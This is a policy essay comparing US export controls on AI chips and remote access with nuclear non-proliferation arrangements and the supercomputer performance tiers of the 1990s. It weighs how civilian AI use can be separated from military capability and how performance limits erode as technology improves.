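The chip rules need even less consent than a suppliers' club, because the United States did not have to agree on them with other suppliers. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law can apply to a chip made in Taiwan if American technology helped to make it. The rule dates from 1959 but mattered little to the chip industry until 2020, when BIS used it to require foreign foundries to get a licence before making Huawei's chips with American tools or software. TSMC depended on those tools, so it stopped supplying Huawei that September. In October 2022 BIS extended the approach to advanced chips and supercomputers for China as a whole.

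The 2026 remote-access rule still applies to a chip after delivery because, as WilmerHale notes, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer. A Malaysian data centre could therefore make a transfer under American law by taking on a Chinese customer, without moving any chips.

Such claims work only if foreign companies obey them and those companies' governments do not interfere. In 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour their contracts, and the administration dropped the ban within months. Taiwan, which depends on American military support, did not tell TSMC to defy the United States in 2020. Had TSMC done so, it would have risked losing equipment it could not replace.

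### How allies were brought in

Chipmaking equipment was harder for the United States to control. The October 2022 rules immediately restricted American toolmakers, but the Dutch company ASML and Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron could have taken much of the business the American companies lost. Many of ASML's machines contained too little American technology for US law to cover them. Because so few companies made such machines, the United States did not need to persuade many governments, but a refusal by either the Dutch or the Japanese could have undone much of the policy.

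In 2019, under American pressure, the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's next-best machines in September, though neither country's rules named China.

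Washington then combined pressure with rewards. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some older ASML machines too, and a year later the Dutch government took over their licensing. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries, though not South Korea or Taiwan. A government could thus keep control of its own exporters if it adopted rules that Washington found acceptable.

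South Korea had less room to bargain, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip factories in China that need American tools. In 2023 BIS gave the two companies open-ended permission to bring in equipment. It withdrew that permission in 2025 and replaced it with permission for one year at a time. Taiwan has added its own controls, and in June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its export control list.

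Japan and the Netherlands have their own reasons to worry about China's military, and both kept some say over how they wrote and applied their rules, so coercion is only part of the explanation. But they did not get a say over American sales, which is the main difference from CoCom. In January 2026, BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China while the Dutch government was still restricting what ASML could sell there. The Dutch government could not block the H200 sales, whereas under CoCom's rules a single objection would have been enough to do so.

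### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, is the nearest thing to a club for AI chips. It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven signatories to its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan makes most AI chips but attended the launch as a guest, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

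India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026, thirteen months after the Diffusion Rule had put it under a cap, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). In June the initiative's architect, Jacob Helberg, announced that the Netherlands, Germany, Greece and the European Commission had joined. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama were about to sign. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI. The Philippines expected to sign a framework agreement by the end of the year, despite protests, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

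According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some commentators in India see the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. So far it has looked more like a partnership for investment and coordination. In the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November (Tulsa Today, *Secure Foundations*, 2026), ten participants agreed that protecting sensitive technology is important and resolved to set up working groups. They reaffirmed cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", which leaves each government to write its own. The Netherlands, whose cooperation on chipmaking equipment matters most, was not one of the ten.

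Singapore was a member. On the same day, BIS issued the remote-access rule, and Singapore is among the five countries that now need licences. Membership evidently does not protect a country from American controls. Nuclear suppliers can also refuse to sell to a fellow member, but they judge the sale by guidelines that the buyer helped to write.

### What each arrangement gains and loses

| | Treaty: NPT | Club: Nuclear Suppliers Group | Unilateral rule: US chip controls |
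|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About three years from the first US draft to signature | Three years to the first guidelines; 17 to full-scope safeguards | In effect four days after BIS issued the 2026 rule |
| Coverage | 191 parties, but not India, Pakistan or Israel | 48 suppliers and anyone who buys from them | Chips made with American technology, wherever they are |
| Ease of reversal | Any nuclear-weapon state can block an amendment | Every participant must agree | One government can decide |
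| Consent | Every member | Suppliers, with some later endorsement by buyers | None from buyers; allies' help needed on equipment |
| Enforcement | IAEA inspections, with referral to the Security Council | National licences; no penalty for a member that breaks ranks | US penalties and loss of American technology |

The unilateral rule is the fastest and has the widest reach, but it is less effective for checking what buyers do. The nuclear suppliers could rely on inspectors whom buyers had already agreed to admit, but no international agency inspects data centres. BIS has to depend on the questions exporters ask buyers and on governments such as Malaysia's, whose customs officers have less reason to help enforce a rule their country had no part in making.

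### Rules that one government can change

In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, published in February 2025, Antonia Hmaidi and Wendy Chang of MERICS, a German research institute on China, expected the Diffusion Rule to survive and thought it fitted President Trump's "America first" approach. They also argued that other countries would have to follow American rules until someone else could supply advanced chips, even though few allies accepted "Washington's claim to AI hegemony". Three months later the administration abandoned the rule. Hmaidi and Chang may have been right about other countries' lack of choice, but they could infer little from that about whether the United States would keep its own policy.

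Rules made by suppliers are easy to change, which has some advantages. The EU members that objected to being in the middle tier were out of it within four months, while non-nuclear states have argued about Article VI for more than half a century. A government can also adjust its own chip limits as technology changes, whereas Wassenaar members must wait for Russia's agreement.

But other countries have little reason to make lasting sacrifices for a rule that Washington can quickly drop. ASML cannot easily win back customers that switch to Chinese equipment, and the Dutch government has no assurance that American policy will stay strict enough to make the loss worthwhile. Buyers face the same doubt. Malaysia could tighten its customs checks to earn easier access to chips and then find that a new deal or a new president had changed the conditions.

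The India exemption shows that clubs reverse their rules for favoured countries too. But that reversal took three years, and India had to offer commitments to satisfy doubtful members. The day before the decision, it publicly repeated its moratorium on nuclear testing, which helped win some of them over. The UAE's move to a presumption of approval in July 2026 required only an amendment by BIS. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea had had a vote, they could have asked what the UAE was offering in return and whether other countries could get the same terms for the same offer.

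## Can civilian use be separated from military capability?

The NPT offers most states nuclear energy without nuclear weapons. The Diffusion Rule, according to its defenders, offered most countries useful AI without the means to build the most powerful models. Either offer works only if a supplier can provide the civilian benefit while withholding the military capability. This is partly possible with uranium, because reactor fuel and bomb material are physically different, but there is no such difference between chips for civilian and military use.

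### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, a typical grade for reactor fuel, an enrichment plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 175. To get from there to 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more.

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). They assign each kilogram of uranium a value V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), where *x* is the fraction of its atoms that are uranium-235. The work needed is the total value of the product and the waste minus the total value of the uranium that went in.

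The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as enough material that it cannot rule out a state making a bomb with it. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The table shows what a plant would need to produce the uranium quantity at 90 per cent enrichment. It assumes that the final waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235 and that the plant has a capacity of about 105,000 SWU a year, just enough to supply one large power reactor with 20 tonnes of 4 per cent enriched fuel annually.

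| Starting material | Amount needed | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 per cent) | 6,060 kg | None | 19 days |
| Reactor fuel (4 per cent) | 750 kg | 74 per cent | 5 days |
| 20 per cent uranium | 130 kg | 92 per cent | 1.5 days |
| Weapons-grade uranium (90 per cent) | 28 kg | All | None |

Uranium for reactor fuel is usually enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, which takes 69 to 78 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A plant with a twentieth of the capacity would need about 13 months starting from natural uranium, or a little over three months starting from reactor fuel. All these times are lower limits, because a government would also have to rearrange its centrifuges, turn uranium gas into metal and build the weapon.

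Reactor fuel is fairly safe to supply, because no quantity of uranium enriched to 4 per cent can explode like a nuclear bomb, and a country that only buys fuel has no plant to enrich it further. An enrichment plant is harder to restrict to civilian use, because one built to fuel a single reactor could instead make material for nearly 20 bombs a year.

Reprocessing is the other hard case. A large reactor produces around 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, but the plutonium stays inside spent fuel that is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. Reprocessing removes that protection, and the material is also difficult to account for exactly. The largest commercial plants can separate 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error would leave an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. Roberts,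 in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, doubts that the system could react quickly enough to a diversion even if the agency got better at detecting one, and the five days in the table suggest why.

### Whether civilian help leads to weapons

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

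These agreements do not include the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, which Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, call the most widely available source of nuclear assistance. They found that states receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA because its help is part of what states were promised in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

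Both studies face the objection that a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. The help would then result from its ambition rather than cause it, and refusing it might change little. The objection applies particularly to fuel-cycle aid. Few countries with small power programmes need to make their own fuel, so a request for help with enrichment may be a sign that the government already wants a weapon.

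Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also objects to using agreements as a measure. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted reactors instead, and found that 28 countries had a power reactor running or under construction between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Only five countries (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began a power programme before a weapons programme, and of these only Argentina had a power reactor running when its weapons programme began.

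By his figures, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.20 per cent for the others. But the higher figure comes from only about four cases, and most of the difference disappears after accounting for wealth and industry, which make both reactors and bombs easier to build. The remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Among countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with power programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without them.

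Miller thinks nuclear power programmes make it technically easier but politically harder to build a bomb. Their reactors and foreign contracts attract the attention of spies and inspectors. Iraq after 1981 and Israel in the 1950s got further by working in secret without a power programme. Such a programme also gives a government more to lose from sanctions. At the time of his study, 31 countries ran power reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type.

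His results have limits, some of which he acknowledges. Weapons programmes are so rare that a moderate effect could go undetected, and some comparisons depend on a single case. If North Korea counts as having had a power programme, the success rates become 50 per cent for countries with a power programme and 28.5 per cent for countries without. He also leaves out research reactors, such as the Canadian-supplied one that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. So his findings do not refute Fuhrmann's. Selling a power reactor may do little to spread weapons even if the wider exchange of training, research reactors and fuel-cycle technology does more.

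Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues, from the case of Yugoslavia, that civilian cooperation may often hamper a developing country's technical capacity to build weapons. If he is right, even the usual assumption that civilian help adds to that capacity is uncertain. But Yugoslavia is only one case, and India and Pakistan both built bombs after receiving civilian help.

### Fuel without the factory

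The main policy response has been to supply fuel so reliably that countries have no civilian reason to make it. The IAEA's reserve in Kazakhstan can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor. A member state can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for reasons that are neither commercial nor technical, provided the state is complying with its safeguards agreement. But the reserve holds uranium as a chemical compound, so the buyer still needs a company to make it into fuel rods. A government that fears being cut off might reasonably want a more secure supply than the reserve offers.

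Some governments have nevertheless promised to do without enrichment. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, and it now runs four South Korean-built reactors on imported fuel. The agreement also entitles the UAE to terms no less favourable than those the United States gives other non-nuclear-weapon states in the Middle East, so the UAE's restraint depends partly on what Washington lets its neighbours do.

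Supporters call the UAE's promise the "Gold Standard". Cleary reports in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that Taiwan was the second to accept it. Cleary also reports that Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, soon said she disliked the term because she thought it implied that other American agreements were inadequate. The UAE and Taiwan show that a state can have nuclear power without a fuel industry, but both depend heavily on American protection. The promise is least attractive to the governments that worry suppliers most, those that want enrichment as insurance against a worse future.

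Suppliers can also withhold civilian help that they think is too close to a weapon, but this revives the dispute over Article IV. Cuba, Indonesia, Venezuela and others complained that the IAEA's board was using aid as a political tool when it cancelled or suspended some technical projects in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*. Western diplomats replied that the board could not support projects that might lead to proliferation.

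The overlap between civilian and military use has one advantage. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021) argues that a government caught working towards a bomb is more likely to stop if it can claim that its work was peaceful all along, and so avoid public humiliation. A ban on all enrichment makes cheating easier to recognise but removes this excuse. The excuse also makes inspectors' work harder, because a government that denies its past work will not help them understand it.

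### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares AI with uranium in an appendix. Miners and mills turn ore into uranium concentrate, which a plant enriches to a low or high grade. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Each step is slow, difficult and expensive, so officials have a chance to monitor it.

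They admit that the comparison is inexact. Enrichment changes uranium, but a chip carries out training without being changed by it, so the chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They add that a capable model has many more uses than enriched uranium. Chips also give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect at a border.

The most serious difference is that someone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can run the model without having trained it. Knowing how a bomb works has seldom been enough to build one, because a state still needs the fissile material.

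If AI chips are like centrifuges, selling them to a country and asking it to use them peacefully is like selling it an enrichment plant, which nuclear suppliers try hard to avoid. Exporting reactor fuel is safer, and the closest equivalent in AI is selling access to a finished model.

An inspector can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains to learn whether it suits a reactor or a bomb, but no measurement of a chip shows whether it suits civilian or military use. Training a model to read medical scans and training one to attack computer networks both consist largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a cluster can switch from one to the other within a day. A single model can also have both uses. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws, for example, can help people fix those flaws or exploit them.

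### Where rules have drawn the line

Because no physical difference separates civilian from military chips, officials have looked for substitutes. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses the power of each chip, easing sales of H200-class chips to China but not of stronger ones. A limit on chip power is less reliable than one on uranium enrichment. No quantity of 4 per cent enriched uranium can make a bomb without further enrichment, whereas a buyer can connect many weaker chips to do the work of fewer strong ones, using more electricity and networking.

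A cap on a country's chips makes the largest training projects harder, but it does not separate civilian from military use. A hospital and an army draw on the same allowance, and the government decides which gets chips first and might well choose the army. A cap also does little about projects that need few chips. Sastry and colleagues identify this as a limit of controlling computing power, since some narrow models with dangerous capabilities need little of it.

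The Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 training operations came closer to measuring the model itself, but it measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do. BIS justified the rule partly with the example of a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialised model might need far fewer than 10^26 operations, so it could have fallen below the threshold.

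A training threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halved each year. Three years after a government set a limit of 10^26 operations, a model just under the limit would be as capable as one that had originally needed eight times as many. BIS planned for the threshold to rise with published models. This would have kept the rule from covering widely available capabilities, but it could still have missed new ones that needed less computing power. Because of such improvements, Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may affect when others get a capability more than whether they do. The physics of uranium does not change, although better centrifuges make enrichment cheaper.

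The remote-access rule relies mainly on who the customer is. A Chinese hospital group that rents 800 H100s to train a model for reading scans counts towards the limit just as a Chinese defence company does. BIS also looks past the direct customer, to stop companies from hiding behind intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement can apply when a customer from elsewhere uses the data centre to train models for a Chinese company or to provide models to one. A software firm in Singapore could therefore make its data centre subject to the rule by serving a bank in Shanghai on a large enough scale. Nationality is easier to check than purpose, but checking it now means following a chain of customers, and each extra step makes the check less reliable.

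The exemption for commercial recommender systems is the rule's only attempt to distinguish between uses. It covers systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on factors such as a user's past behaviour. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a system does not qualify if it generates text, images, software or any other new content.

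The exemption is a sensible place to look for a civilian category, because a model that only ranks shoes by likely interest cannot write malicious code or explain how to grow a virus. But it covers very little of what civilians want from AI. A model that drafts a radiologist's report is excluded because it generates text, and one that only sorts scans by urgency is excluded because it does not recommend anything commercial. A social media feed can qualify, even though its operator could use it to promote propaganda.

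The chips that run an exempt system can also do other work. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier has made, but a report filed in advance cannot show what the chips do a month later. Verifying the exemption would require continuous monitoring of the work, and the software for recognising AI training has not yet been tested against operators who disguise it. It is also unclear how long the exemption lasts. Katten points out that the rule's preamble requires operators serving recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days, which conflicts with the exemption in the rule's text.

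### Supervised access as fuel

Officials could avoid many of these problems by letting a country use a model in a data centre abroad, as O'Keefe suggests, without giving it the chips or the weights. This would be like selling a country reactor fuel without giving it an enrichment plant. The company running the model could check who its customers were, refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close the accounts of customers who misused the service.

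Providing a model as a service gives the supplier more control in some respects than providing reactor fuel. Once fuel is in a reactor, the supplier depends on inspectors to learn what happens to it, whereas the operator of a model can examine every request. The service also produces no plutonium, but a customer can collect enough of the model's answers to train a model of its own. The supplier has to watch for that, much as nuclear suppliers watch what happens to spent fuel.

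The comparison is weakest once the product reaches the user. Turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes an enrichment or reprocessing plant and considerable time, whereas an AI answer that contains a working method of attack is dangerous as soon as it arrives. The operator therefore has to separate good uses from bad ones request by request, and as the earlier example of the persuasive email shows, it may be hard to tell what a request is for.

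Anthropic's staged release of Mythos Preview in 2026, to about 200 organisations in all, is the best test of this separation so far. It showed that a company can share a dangerous capability with some users and withhold it from the rest. But Anthropic did this mainly by choosing the users, and 200 organisations is far short of the scale needed to serve every hospital in Kenya. BIS's June order against foreign access to two later models, reportedly prompted by a possible way around their safeguards, suggests that the US government did not trust supervising requests to be enough on its own.

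The June order also showed that buyers can't rely on such access. A reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already in its core, so a government that loses its supplier has time to find another. The EU's cybersecurity agency had no such reserve when the order took away the access Anthropic had promised it. An AI counterpart to the fuel bank would need a copy of a capable model in a neutral country, enough chips to run it, and agreed rules on who could be refused. It would also be a tempting target for thieves, since model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied.

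Countries can already build a cheaper reserve, in case a supplier cuts them off, by downloading a published model and running it on whatever chips they have. Unlike nuclear fuel, the model does not run out. But running it themselves removes the supervision that made the supplier's service safe to offer.

The UAE's choices suggest that a supervised service can satisfy a state that could afford more in nuclear power, but not fully in AI. The UAE wanted nuclear power for electricity, and it gave up enrichment because imported fuel meets nearly all of that need. For AI, it has bargained for chips in its own data centres, though it could have paid to use American models instead. Domestic data centres bring in foreign business, give the UAE more control over its own data, and make it harder for a foreign government to switch off the models its hospitals and banks use.

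## Country tiers for supercomputers in the 1990s

No physical test separates civilian chips from military ones, so US rules limit how much computing power each class of country can get. An earlier US system, which President Clinton announced in October 1995, sorted countries into four tiers and limited the power of the computers that most of them could buy without a licence. By January 2002 the limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia had risen 27-fold. This history is the closest available test of whether a performance limit can remain effective as the technology improves.

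### Four tiers

Supercomputers were once easy to control because there were few of them and American firms made almost all of them. When Japan became a serious competitor, the American and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. At first they kept a list of the ten or so most powerful machines. Buyers could face conditions such as 24-hour surveillance or software that recorded what the computer was doing. In 1991 the governments replaced the list with a performance limit. According to *Building on the Basics* (Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, 1995), they also required strict safeguards on sales to countries of concern, including those that had not signed the NPT. A state outside the treaty could therefore find it harder to buy computers as well as reactors.

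The 1995 system took effect in January 1996. It set its limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS):

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, needed no licences.
- **Tier 2**, which included South America, South Africa and much of South-East Asia, needed a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** had 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Civilian buyers needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers above 2,000.
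- **Tier 4**, which included Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that a country's tier depended on its record on non-proliferation, its relations with the United States and the risk that it would divert supercomputers. Tier 3 contained the three states that never joined the NPT, but also two of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states. Brazil, Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic moved up to the top tier in 1999, and Bulgaria followed in 2006 after strengthening its export controls.

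The separate limits for civilian and military buyers have no close counterpart in the chip rules. These limits worked only if American officials could find out who was using a computer, and China decided when those officials could visit. By January 2002, about 700 checks in China were outstanding, although some were for computers no longer powerful enough to need controls. The United States had already dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in August 2000.

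### What MTOPS measured

CoCom, the Western export control group, adopted the measure in 1990. Manufacturers rated a processor by counting the operations it could in theory complete each second, giving less weight to operations on shorter numbers. The weight was 1/3 + *w*/96, where *w* is the length of the number in bits, so a 64-bit operation counted fully and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

Each extra processor added less to a computer's rating than the first. According to figures that manufacturers gave the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, one 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon rated 1,283 MTOPS and eight together rated 8,983, so each extra processor added 1,100, or about 86 per cent of the first one's rating.

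The MTOPS rating depended heavily on clock speed. A 733-megahertz Pentium III ran a third faster than the 550-megahertz version and had a rating a third higher. But real programs spend much of their time waiting for data, and the rating did not include the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. Experts at a meeting sponsored by the Defense Department in December 1997 found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to their ratings, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000).

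TPP, the measure in today's chip rules, has a similar weakness. It does not account for the H200's larger memory, which makes that chip better than the H100 at running many AI models.

### How the limits rose

The table shows the tier 3 limits, which come from GAO's reports, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
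|---|---|---|
| October 1995 (in force January 1996) | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the civilian limit doubled 4.8 times, or once every 15 months on average. It rose by only three-quarters in the first three and a half years, then doubled about every eight months. The military limit started lower and doubled every 11 months on average.

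Congress had tried to slow this down through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, even if the sale did not need a licence. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. To raise the threshold, the president had to report to Congress on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security, then wait six months. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

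The procedure rarely led to closer scrutiny. From November 1997 to August 1999 the government approved 4,092 computers for export to tier 3 countries, nearly half of them for China, and only 141 required a licence, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999).

Meanwhile, ordinary computers were reaching the limits. By October 1999, a single AMD Athlon processor was rated at 2,130 MTOPS, and Motorola's G4, which Apple used in its desktop computers, was rated at 2,469. Selling one desktop computer to a civilian in Russia could therefore require notice to four government departments.

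The government responded by setting the limits just above what the mass market was about to offer. Manufacturers expected servers with four and eight Pentium processors to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, and the limits announced in July 1999 were 6,500 and 12,300. In his report to Congress, the president accepted that computers in this range had important military uses but said they should be released because they were too widely available to control. By 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, which put many of them above the original civilian limit for tier 3.

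Technology does not fully explain the January 2002 increase in the limit, which an industry coalition had requested. The government told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO (2002) contacted all ten, found that only Unisys was making such a machine, and called the increase premature. It also found that computers at or below the new limit met 98 per cent of the US Defense Department's computing needs.

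Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. They agreed to revise their list that December, and BIS's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the revision raised the limit to 190,000. Lobbying therefore probably brought forward an increase that would have happened anyway.

### Where a limit makes sense

Goodman and his co-authors had given officials a method for choosing a limit. They argued that controls on powerful computers rest on three premises: some important military problems require such computers, some countries of concern can use them for those problems, and governments can control the machines. A useful limit therefore has to be above the computing power that governments cannot control, but low enough to cover the machines that important military uses require.

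To estimate the performance level below which computers could not be controlled, they looked at how many machines companies made, how small they were, how many dealers sold them and how easily a buyer could add processors. They also considered what countries of concern could build for themselves. In mid-1995 they put this lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found one group of military research uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another group, at about 10,000, included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles.

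The government's limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers fell between these levels. Its limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was well below the level the study considered controllable, though a government might still refuse to help a foreign army that could get the machines elsewhere.

The study also predicted that the gap would soon close, with the uncontrollable level reaching about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceeding 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the civilian limit would be useful for two years at most, but it stayed in place for three and a half. The study had recommended annual reviews.

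Both bounds are open to dispute. GAO (1998) concluded that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The computing power a weapon needs is also hard to determine, because engineers tend to use the best machine they can get. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a report that designers of the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter aircraft, used a 958-MTOPS computer. A military buyer in tier 3 could have bought such a computer without a licence.

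In their follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer found that controls were still viable but much weaker. According to its abstract, military uses were plentiful, but it was increasingly hard to find any that strongly satisfied all three premises.

### Joining small machines

The limits applied to individual computers, but buyers could connect many small ones into a cluster. By May 1999 clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set for tier 3 more than a year later. GAO concluded in 2000 that clustering made the system ineffective. No new way of rating individual machines would have solved the problem.

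Clusters were not perfect substitutes for supercomputers. Engineers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster's capabilities were not comparable to those of a single powerful machine. The State Department still thought clusters had made supercomputers impossible to control effectively.

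Both departments could be right about different tasks. Testing hundreds of separate aircraft designs is easy to divide among cheap computers. Simulating one explosion is harder to divide, because each processor repeatedly needs results from the others and may have to wait for a slow network.

In 2006 the United States adopted a new measure that reflected this difference. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) counts only calculations on the long numbers used in scientific simulations, then multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", equivalent to about 0.83 trillion calculations per second on vector processors or 2.5 trillion on others.

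BIS set the limit so that it would free the kind of cluster China had already built from control but still cover specialised machines. The new measure was better, but the technology kept improving. A single H100 can perform about 34 trillion calculations of this kind per second, so even at the lower weight its score is more than 13 times the 2006 limit.

### The same test for AI chips

Goodman and colleagues' method also works for AI chips. A limit makes sense if it is above the computing power buyers can get despite the controls and below what a dangerous use requires.

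AI chips are easier to control than the computers of the 1990s in two respects. The current rules restrict the chips themselves, and only a few plants can make the best ones. The rules of the 1990s restricted finished computers but not most of their parts. In 1999, American companies could ship processors rated up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia, and processors of any speed to civilian buyers in Israel.

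The other advantage is that AI clusters are much larger. A cluster that exceeded the 1999 limits could fit in a room, whereas training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. BIS now also counts the combined computing power that pooled data centres rent to restricted customers, which closes one version of the loophole that defeated the old limits.

Export controls are harder to maintain when the computing power needed for a task falls. A simulation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1995 still needed roughly that much a few years later, unless someone found a better method. AI developers find better methods regularly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance with a language model had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The gap between the two bounds can therefore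 close from both sides.

Suppose a dangerous capability needs 100 times as much computing power as a buyer can get despite the controls, and the amount the buyer can get doubles every 30 months, roughly the pace that Goodman and colleagues forecast in 1995. The buyer would have enough computing power in almost 17 years if the requirement stayed fixed, or in about three and a half years if the requirement also halved every eight months.

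Another difference from the 1990s is that published model weights spare a buyer the cost of training. A buyer in the 1990s who copied weapons software still needed a computer powerful enough to run it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that published models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. It also found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card performed about as well as the best models of six to 12 months earlier.

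These estimates come from standard tests, so they may exaggerate how quickly dangerous skills spread. Developers can train a small model to do well on popular tests, and a small model that answers questions as well as a larger one may still fail at a long cyberattack. The delay could also grow if the companies that publish strong models stopped doing so.

How much the erosion matters depends on the aim of the controls. If governments want to keep a particular capability from terrorists, the controls fail once a model with that capability is freely available, no matter how many chips the next model needs. If they want to stay ahead of China, they only need to keep the newest models out of its reach, and those still require very large clusters. Chip limits could therefore fail to keep a capability from terrorists long before they fail to preserve a lead over China.

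### Signs that the chip limits are eroding

One sign would be ordinary products exceeding the limits, as desktop computers did in 1999. This has already happened once with chips, in October 2023, when BIS tightened its controls and they covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Nvidia then made a slower version for China. If more consumer products exceed the limits, BIS will have to enforce them in a mass market or raise them.

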